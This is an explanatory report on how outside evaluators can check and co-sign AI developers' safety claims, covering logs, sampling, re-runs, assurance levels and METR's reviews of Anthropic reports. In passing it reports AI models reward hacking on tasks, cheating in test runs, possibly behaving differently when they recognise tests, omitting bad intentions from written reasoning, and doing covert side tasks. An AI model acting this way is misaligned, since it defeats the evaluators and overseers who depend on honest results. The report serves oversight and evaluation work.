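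The order in the table is approximate, because an evaluator can agree with a conclusion after only reading the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". An evaluator that has recomputed one score may know more about that score than one that has read the whole report and agrees with it. A statement of agreement should therefore list the checks behind it.

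### Dates, observers and logs

An evaluator can sign that a file existed at a certain time without judging its content. Such a signature is more useful when the file is a plan for a test that hasn't happened yet. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes this as preregistration, in which researchers settle their approach and aims before they collect data. If Alder had signed the hash of a plan for 100 tasks in May, the developer couldn't have dropped four in June and claimed that it had only ever planned 96.

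Someone who watches the run can confirm that a running system produced the answers and that nobody typed them in afterwards. But they can't see which model is producing the answers, and the developer may have chosen the settings after repeated practice runs. The International Network tells evaluators to label each log with the purpose of the run, such as debugging or final testing. If the developer labels its logs this way, Alder can ask about the runs it didn't see.

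Alder needs the full logs to recompute a score. According to the same guidance, these should include everything the model received and produced, and any interaction with its environment. If another model graded the answers, the evaluator also needs that model's logs and should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. Heron 2's scoring program only compares answers with known solutions, so Alder's recalculation might take an afternoon.

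The recorded passes and failures can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator that only recalculated the result from the recorded passes would have confirmed the 13-hour estimate.

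In a hacking test, the developer wants a low score, so errors that lower the score matter more than errors that raise it. A model gets the same zero whether it refuses the task, tries and fails, or can't complete it because a file is missing. OpenAI recommends reporting how many samples refusals affected. When Alder reads Heron 2's failed transcripts, it should sort them into refusals, broken tasks and real failures. If 40 of the 88 failures were refusals, the score of 12 would be weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

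### How many transcripts to check

Alder could look at every task in the hacking test because there were only 100. A larger test might produce 10,000 transcripts, and an evaluator would have to check a random sample. If a share p of the transcripts is false and the evaluator checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false transcript is roughly:

```
chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 2%,    n = 150:   1 − 0.98^150    ≈ 95%
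p = 0.5%,  n = 150:   1 − 0.995^150   ≈ 53%
```

Checking 150 randomly chosen transcripts gives the evaluator about a 95% chance of catching a developer that altered one in fifty, but only about a 53% chance if the developer altered one in two hundred. Raising that second chance to 95% would take about 600 checks. If 150 random checks find no alterations, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 2% of the transcripts were altered. Signing that statement would be better than signing "we found no alterations", which could be true after only three checks.

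For an average score, missing a few alterations may not matter much. Altering 0.5% of the results moves the score by at most half a percentage point, which is important only if the score is close to a limit. A single missed alteration matters more when a claim depends on every transcript. Suppose the developer says that in 10,000 runs the model never tried to leave its test environment, but has altered the one transcript where it did. A random sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including that transcript. For claims like this, the evaluator should search all the transcripts with software and then read whatever it flags. The International Network suggests this combination of automated scanning and manual review, and also suggests comparing the scanner's output with human labels on a sample.

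The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises every false transcript it reads. A hash can't reveal alterations made before signing, so the evaluator has to either compare the transcript with something else, such as the records of the servers that ran the model, or repeat the task. If it recognises only half of the false transcripts, the 95% falls to 78%.

### What a re-run can detect

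The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors trying to repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which they often can't get. A full re-run is also expensive, so assessors more commonly repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit.

Even a faithful re-run will give a slightly different score. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the developer and the evaluator each draw 500 questions at random from a very large pool. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance:

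```
standard error of one score = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500)  ≈ 2.2 points
standard error of the gap   = √2 × 2.2            ≈ 3.1 points
95% margin for the gap      = 1.96 × 3.1          ≈ 6 points
```

Two honest parties could therefore report 57% and 63%, and the difference would not be grounds for dispute. The same margin also makes a dishonest score hard to detect. If a developer adds four points to its real score, a re-run of this size will flag the difference only about one time in four. To reduce the margin to two points, each party would need about 4,600 questions.

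Much of the six-point margin comes from luck in drawing the questions, since one sample may be harder than the other. If the evaluator re-uses the developer's 500 questions, that luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. The remaining source of chance is the model's own inconsistency. The margin then depends on d, the share of questions on which the result changes between two honest runs:

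```
95% margin = 1.96 × √(d / 500)

d = 10%:  2.8 points
d = 2%:   1.2 points
```

The evaluator can also check whether the changes mostly favor the developer. Suppose the result differs on 50 of the 500 questions, and in 40 of those cases the developer's log has the correct answer and the re-run has the wrong one. If the changes were random, about half should go each way, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 40,000 re-runs. The six-point gap in total scores would be weaker evidence, since it could be due to chance if the two scores came from separate samples. The evaluator would also know which 40 questions to ask about.

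Some changes in the outputs are normal even when both parties set the temperature to zero. The International Network warns that outputs still vary for other reasons, such as how the provider groups requests. An evaluator can find out how much variation to expect by running the questions twice itself and counting the changes.

Repeating the same questions won't reveal whether they and their answers leaked into the model's training data. If they did, the score will be too high both times and the two runs will agree. Only new questions can expose this, though with a wider margin. An evaluator with enough time should probably do both and report the two results separately.

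Alder's own re-run was much smaller, at 30 tasks. If a tenth of Heron 2's results change between runs, Alder should expect about three changes, and all three would favour the developer by chance one time in eight. The re-run would have exposed a developer that invented its results wholesale, but not one that quietly removed two or three successes.

### The evaluator's own tests

A perfect re-run of a weak test gives the same weak evidence twice. To find out whether the test itself was adequate, the evaluator has to choose its own tasks and methods, and the right methods depend on the claim. OpenAI distinguishes three:

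- For a claim about what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- For a claim that one model outperforms another, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.
- For a claim that safeguards hold, it should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated hacking exercises by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability. Alder had the same problem with Heron 2, which solved eight more tasks in October when it had room to finish its answers.

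An evaluator trying to bring out a model's abilities may keep adjusting its prompts until the model does well on a set of tasks. If it then reports the score on those same tasks, the score will be too high. The International Network recommends setting aside a few tasks for exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% untouched for the final result. With only 100 tasks, that leaves at most 30 for the final score, so chance has a large effect on it. According to the guidance, the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

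OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks those who test capabilities to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent. OpenAI has a stake in the results, but in a hacking test it benefits from a low score, so there is little reason to distrust advice that would raise the score. In a test of useful programming skills, the same advice would make its models look better, so an evaluator who follows it should disclose that.

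An evaluator that supplements the developer's expertise may end up vouching for its own work. Suppose Heron 2's developer had no hacking experts and hired Alder to design the test. Alder could truthfully sign the results, but the hospital would still lack a second opinion. The statement should name both who designed the test and who ran it.

### Agreeing with a conclusion

Before Alder agrees that Heron 2 "cannot meaningfully assist attackers", it has to decide whether the test measures that. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review. One of its examples concerns "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find hidden text by breaking into a practice system. Reviewers ask whether these exercises test real offensive ability or just puzzle-solving. They can do this without running the test, but then they will miss any bug that appears only when it runs. A co-signed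 statement should probably list the methodology review on a separate line, because an evaluator can judge a test well designed without checking the score, or check the score without judging the design.

In what the Forum calls a holistic review, reviewers follow the whole argument from the evidence to the decision. They look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignoring unfavourable results, or assuming that attackers will give up easily. They work mostly from documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work, and the Forum accepts that this limits what they can learn about how the safeguards perform under stress. No agreed standards exist yet, so the Forum presents all of this as a description of what its members do or are considering.

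An evaluator may also agree with reservations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The predicate therefore needs to let evaluators record reservations, which a format with only "agree" and "disagree" would omit.

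An evaluator may have no reliable way to decide whether to agree with some conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about this that anyone could cleanly verify. An evaluator can still sign an honest opinion on such a question, but should label it as an opinion.

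### The accountants' terms

Accountants distinguish their engagements by how much they conclude. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out checks the client has accepted in advance and reports the factual findings without an overall conclusion. In a limited assurance engagement, the accountant does enough work to say that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to change a reader's decision. In a reasonable assurance engagement, such as the annual audit of a company's accounts, the accountant gathers much more evidence and gives a positive opinion that the claim is right in all material respects.

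Most of Alder's July statement resembles a report on agreed-upon procedures. It gives facts, such as "We reran 30 tasks and the model solved 4", and leaves the hospital to work out what follows from them. This kind of report suits a field with few standards, because the evaluator doesn't have to promise more than it knows. The weakness is that someone has to choose the procedures. If the developer does, it can direct the evaluator towards the parts of the test that it knows are sound, and every fact in the report will be correct and reassuring.

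Reasonable assurance would be much harder to give. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for judging a claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist attackers". At present, an evaluator should probably sign a list of procedures and findings, and add a conclusion only where it can say what standard it applied.

Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. An evaluator could likewise have the person in charge sign under her own name instead of using the organisation's automated account.

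### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe AVERI's four assurance levels in detail. A high level can apply to an unfavourable conclusion as well as a favourable one. Each level includes the access provided by the levels below it. The last column shows the position in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; the company's written statements | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; a limited search for weaknesses; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
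| 2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive attacks; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
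| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; full access for several independently chosen teams | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They might typically conclude that in three weeks of testing they "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which resembles an accountant's limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call such an engagement an audit. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch a company that reports only its best results. They would still probably miss a secret training run or a carefully planned fraud.

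Level 3 should expose most deliberate concealment, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Level 4 is meant for parties that assume the other side will cheat, such as the United States and China in an agreement on AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 around $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

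Alder's twelve-day review would be level 1 at best. Alder used a level 2 method when it repeated some of the developer's tests, but it looked at only one test and took the hash of the model's files from the developer. The level and the list of checks therefore give the hospital different information, and a co-signed statement should include both.

Evaluators also need something to sign when a developer refuses them access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses without good reason. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) builds this into a four-point rating, whose lowest grade is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". If lack of access prevents the assessor from rating even one part of the system's life cycle, the whole system gets that grade. This is harsh, but it stops a developer from improving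 its rating by hiding the worst part.

### Whether practice has moved beyond level 1

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible. Access has since improved for at least one evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

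The first large product of that closer access was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, using the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR didn't assign the study a level, but its duration and access look more like level 2 than level 1. However, it addressed only one question, whereas a level 2 audit would also verify most of the company's safety case and check that the models under review were the ones in use.

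Readers also can't check most of what METR relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let METR share its main conclusions about risk. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. METR could have published hashes of the redacted documents, so that if Anthropic later released them, readers could confirm they were the same ones METR saw.

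Nobody appears to have reached level 3, which requires several years of work and authority to examine anything in the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) still uses the four levels as a reference point, and it points out that no existing audit scheme checks whether the company's staff understand the systems they are building. This could become a serious omission as AI does more of the research, because an auditor who interviews staff about a safety decision learns little if they are only repeating a model's explanation.

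## What outside evaluators have published about developers' reports so far

The closest existing practice to a co-signature is a published review, in which an outside evaluator reads a developer's report about its own models, asks questions, and publishes an opinion under the evaluator's name. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has probably done the most of this. Since October 2025 it has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one joint report on four companies.

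None of these appears to carry a cryptographic signature or to give the hash of the document METR reviewed. Readers know METR wrote a review because it is on METR's website, and they have to identify the reviewed report by its title and date. The October 2025 review and one from March 2026 end with a canary string, which looks like a hash but is a label that helps AI developers find a document and keep it out of their training data.

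### What METR sees and how it rates a claim

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private evidence behind its opinion. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusion would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each.

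One assumption concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model may learn to leave out bad intentions if training penalises it for writing them down, and people who monitor its reasoning will then learn less. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

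METR could not check everything equally well. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It published the checklist without Anthropic's answers.

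METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might be able to act on bad goals "instinctually", without any written reasoning that would reveal them. METR had raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of its review. The published version had 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had changed its report in response to the draft.

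A signed format would have been most useful for the checklist. Anthropic could have signed its answers and published only their hash, then done the same for the corrected answer. If an answer later turned out to be false, an employee or a regulator could show what the company had told METR and when. Signing wouldn't have uncovered the mistake about training, which came out because METR asked a follow-up question. One interview would also still have been a weak check on the other answers.

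METR's ratings could go into a signed statement almost unchanged. For each major claim in the report, METR says whether the developer gave adequate information, whether the reasoning is rigorous, and whether METR agrees. Separate ratings are useful because a developer can reach a correct conclusion by a poor argument. METR also grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, where a critical issue is likely to affect the report's key conclusion.

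### Reviewing a report that keeps changing

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a report on the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed that version too and published both reviews on 12 March.

The two reviews have the same title and overall conclusion, but the second drops two significant issues, six minor ones and one already settled in private correspondence. Someone who knows only that "METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report" can't tell whether METR still objects to a particular passage.

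Neither review necessarily covered the text the public would read. METR expected the public report to match the 3 March version "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised a new review if later changes affected its opinion. The promise is sensible, but readers have to trust METR to notice the changes.

If each review had included a hash of the file reviewed, anyone could have compared it with the public report's hash. But METR's hash would not have matched, even if Anthropic had changed nothing else, because METR read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report. METR would have needed to sign a statement such as "We reviewed file A. We have compared it with the public file B, and they differ only in five marked passages." Alternatively, Anthropic could have hashed each passage separately and combined those hashes into one root hash. The public report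 could then have shown the hash of each redacted passage, and both versions would have produced the same root hash.

METR recommends reading its first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Someone who read only the second would also miss some of the problems that Anthropic had to fix. In a signed format, both statements should therefore remain in force, each for the version of the report it covers, and the second should link to the first.

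#### Evidence outside the reviewed document

The March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was uncertain, however, about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from the company's tests. It thought the model might recognise that the test scenarios were artificial and behave differently in them.

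METR's own tests of how long a task the models could complete had also turned up 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though METR warns that it hadn't used identical methods to look for cheating in the two models. Against this, it weighed the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks without a major incident, and said that it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion.

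Other evidence came from private correspondence between METR and Anthropic. METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic explained things that don't appear in the report. Anthropic also told METR about problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model probably performed worse than the report claimed. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

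If METR had only signed Anthropic's evidence and added "we agree", readers might have concluded that the evidence in the report had persuaded METR. A better statement would list METR's own test results, the public record up to March and the private answers as separate inputs, with a hash for each input that is a file. Readers couldn't read the private answers, but they could see how much METR's opinion depended on them.

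#### A right conclusion with inadequate support

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it, and would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. It based its agreement mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

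Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% had to give the same answer. Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

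METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this summary was wrong because one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers, and signing that review would not have corrected it. METR had not seen the follow-up conversations, and even in May it had received only summaries of them.

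If the evaluation bundle had included all 16 anonymized responses and the follow-up messages, METR could have counted the responses itself. An access field reading "we saw summaries of the follow-up" would also have shown readers where there might be a mistake. But no file format would have fixed the survey's wording or shown how strongly the employees really held their views.

METR again published two reviews, on 8 May. The original review covers the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated one covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and removes the objection about the miscounted answer because METR assumed Anthropic would correct it. Nobody could sign such a review in the normal way, because a text that doesn't exist yet has no hash. METR could have signed the original review in May and waited to sign the updated one until Anthropic had published its correction. This would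 have taken longer, but Anthropic couldn't have benefited from a correction before making it.

### Evaluators' results inside system cards

Some outside results appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. For example, one card has a section on Apollo Research's tests of an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot. The GPT-5 system card has a section on METR's evaluation, which METR also reported separately.

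OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for more than one model, and METR's own report did not make clear enough which one it had tested. When a reader asked, METR's Lucas Sato replied that it was gpt-5-thinking, agreed that the report should specify this, and noted that the system card was clearer. A signed statement with a required field for the model identifier would have prevented the confusion. Since OpenAI hosts GPT-5 and hasn't released its files, METR would have had to take any hash of them from OpenAI, as Alder did from its developer.

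Sato also listed what METR had redacted from the public report: details of OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), however, OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

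A section in a system card reaches people who would never look for the evaluator's website, and the developer's willingness to include it is some evidence that the developer accepts the description. But the developer publishes the document and can shorten the section or revise it later. The evaluator could guard against this by signing its own text and asking the developer to print the hash of that text in the system card, so that readers could find the original and spot any differences. This would not help an evaluator who had too little time, or who tested a model that the developer later changed.

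Evaluators can also publish the developer's reply alongside their advice. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, along with details of OpenAI's follow-up. In a document with this format, each party could sign its own part.

### What companies may remove

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions to the 2025 sabotage report. METR used four tests:

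- **Scope:** what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** do its public reasons fit what it removed?
- **Balance:** does the redaction weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does the missing text matter to any of the reviewer's disagreements?

The redactions in that report were small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Anthropic also followed METR's recommendation to summarise some missing information about the differences between its models.

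In March 2026 METR applied the same tests to the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. It thought all of them were reasonable, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic had attributed one redaction to "public safety reasons", and METR would also have cited operational security.

Checking redactions suits a co-signature, because only someone who has read a redacted passage can say whether the stated reason for hiding it is true. The evaluator's signed statement could list each redaction with its hash, the company's reason and the evaluator's opinion of that reason.

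The companies also had some control over METR's own text, as this table shows:

| METR's publication | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot sabotage report | Check the review for confidential information | Asked for no changes |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 report | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
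| May 2026, automated research | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | No redactions |
| May 2026, *Frontier Risk Report* | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project | Companies removed some supporting details |
| November 2026, research acceleration | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

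The veto seems more worrying than the redactions. If a company can block any review it dislikes, the public may see only the favourable ones, each with a valid signature. In Anthropic's favour, it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so the public could have noticed if the review never appeared. It also let METR publish the May review, which criticised the company's main evidence at length. METR described the veto as part of a pilot arrangement and wanted to limit companies to redactions in future.

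#### Leaving without notice

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had a different procedure because it covered four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and it considered each company as a whole instead of a particular model release. The process went roughly like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to internal models, along with non-public information about what they could do and how the company used and monitored them.
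2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response, to correct details or add information. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit some reports for approval.

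But until a company approved its information in the third step, it could leave the project without METR announcing it. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew after seeing METR's private report.

METR openly acknowledges this and other compromises but stands by its conclusions. It mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to those conclusions. It offered the companies a silent exit partly because it depends on good relations with them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

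A signed statement at the start could have made departures visible. If METR had entered the names of all participants in a transparency log in February, anyone could have compared them with the names in the final report. But a company that wanted the option to leave quietly might then have refused to join. METR could instead have logged only the number of participants. If the log showed five participants and the report listed four, readers would know that one company had left but not which one, though they might be able to guess because there are so few leading AI developers.

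The third step resembles a co-signature in reverse, because METR wrote the text and the companies approved facts in it. Each company could have signed the approved facts published under its name, but its signature on an anonymised fact would identify the company, so METR would have to sign those facts alone. Signatures also could not show which unflattering claims METR had decided to leave out.

### A public report that understated the private one

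Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company described its research as significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

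Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR still agreed that the risk had been low, so its objection was partly about emphasis. A company's sentence can be literally accurate and still give readers the wrong impression, and only someone who has seen both versions can point this out.

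If Anthropic had signed the private and public versions in August and published both hashes, nobody could later dispute which private text METR had compared with the public one. The hashes wouldn't have shown that the two versions differed in emphasis, because redactions alone would have made the hashes different.

#### Estimating the speed-up from hidden evidence

METR published this review alongside its eleven-week study of Anthropic's research. The study used internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

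Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR also estimated, very tentatively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026.

The public part of the evidence is an analysis of Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. It gives a speed-up factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for uncertainty in the scores. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public analysis alone therefore can't rule out a speed-up as small as 10%, and much of the case for a factor near two must rest on evidence that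 Anthropic redacted.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a report that warns about AI progress speeding up shouldn't help other companies go faster, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason. In 2025 METR told readers it found the redactions justified on balance. This time, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than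 would be ideal".

The assessment could have recorded the team's disagreement more precisely if each member had signed a personal estimate before seeing the others' and METR had published them all. METR disclosed that its staff weren't unanimous, but a single signature for the organisation doesn't show how many people held each view. Individual estimates would have shown the spread of opinion among the few people who had seen the evidence, though they wouldn't have let anyone else judge whether those people were right.

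Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked the company about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

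If Anthropic later agreed to show the evidence to a second evaluator in confidence, that evaluator could use a signed list of the hashes of everything METR had relied on to confirm that it had received every document, unaltered. It could then make and sign its own estimate. The committee would have two opinions about the same evidence, though it still would not have seen any of it.

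## Proving that an evaluation ran as described with secure hardware and cryptography

In the invented example, Alder Evaluations reran 30 hacking tasks through the developer's own service and took the hash of the model's files from the developer. A dishonest developer could have sent Alder's requests to a weaker model without invalidating either signature.

Two techniques could replace some of this trust with evidence. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove which code it loaded. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check the result of a calculation without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs. Either could show that a score came from running a particular program and set of questions on a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the facts that enclaves might let a regulator verify,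 along with whether a developer kept a prohibited dataset out of training.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read its memory and change its programs. With an enclave, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that neither the operating system nor the cloud company has. A developer could load its model into an enclave on someone else's server, and an evaluator could add secret test questions, without either seeing the other's files.

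Both parties first need to know that they are dealing with a genuine enclave that runs the agreed program. They can find out through remote attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describe the process, which would work roughly like this for Alder:

1. Alder sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
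2. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes the code and settings it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The program in the enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key inside.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the nonce and the new public key, using a secret key that chains back to the manufacturer.
5. Alder checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It also checks the nonce, in case someone is replaying an old report.
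6. Alder encrypts its questions so that only the program in that enclave can read them.

The chip signs the resulting attestation, and the manufacturer vouches for the chip's key. But Alder can't learn what the code does from the measurement alone. Someone has to read the source code, build the program and confirm that its hash matches the measurement. Schnabl and colleagues therefore want the enclave's software and build scripts to be public.

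Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the evidence has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor attests to the software and an NVIDIA GPU supplies its own attestation report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole attestation chain passes verification. The hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs.

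### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system with three stages, from preparing a model to answering customers' questions:

| Stage | What goes in | What the enclave does | What it attests to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model (optional) | The developer's encrypted model | Makes a quantised version and returns it to the developer, encrypted | The hashes of the original and the quantised version |
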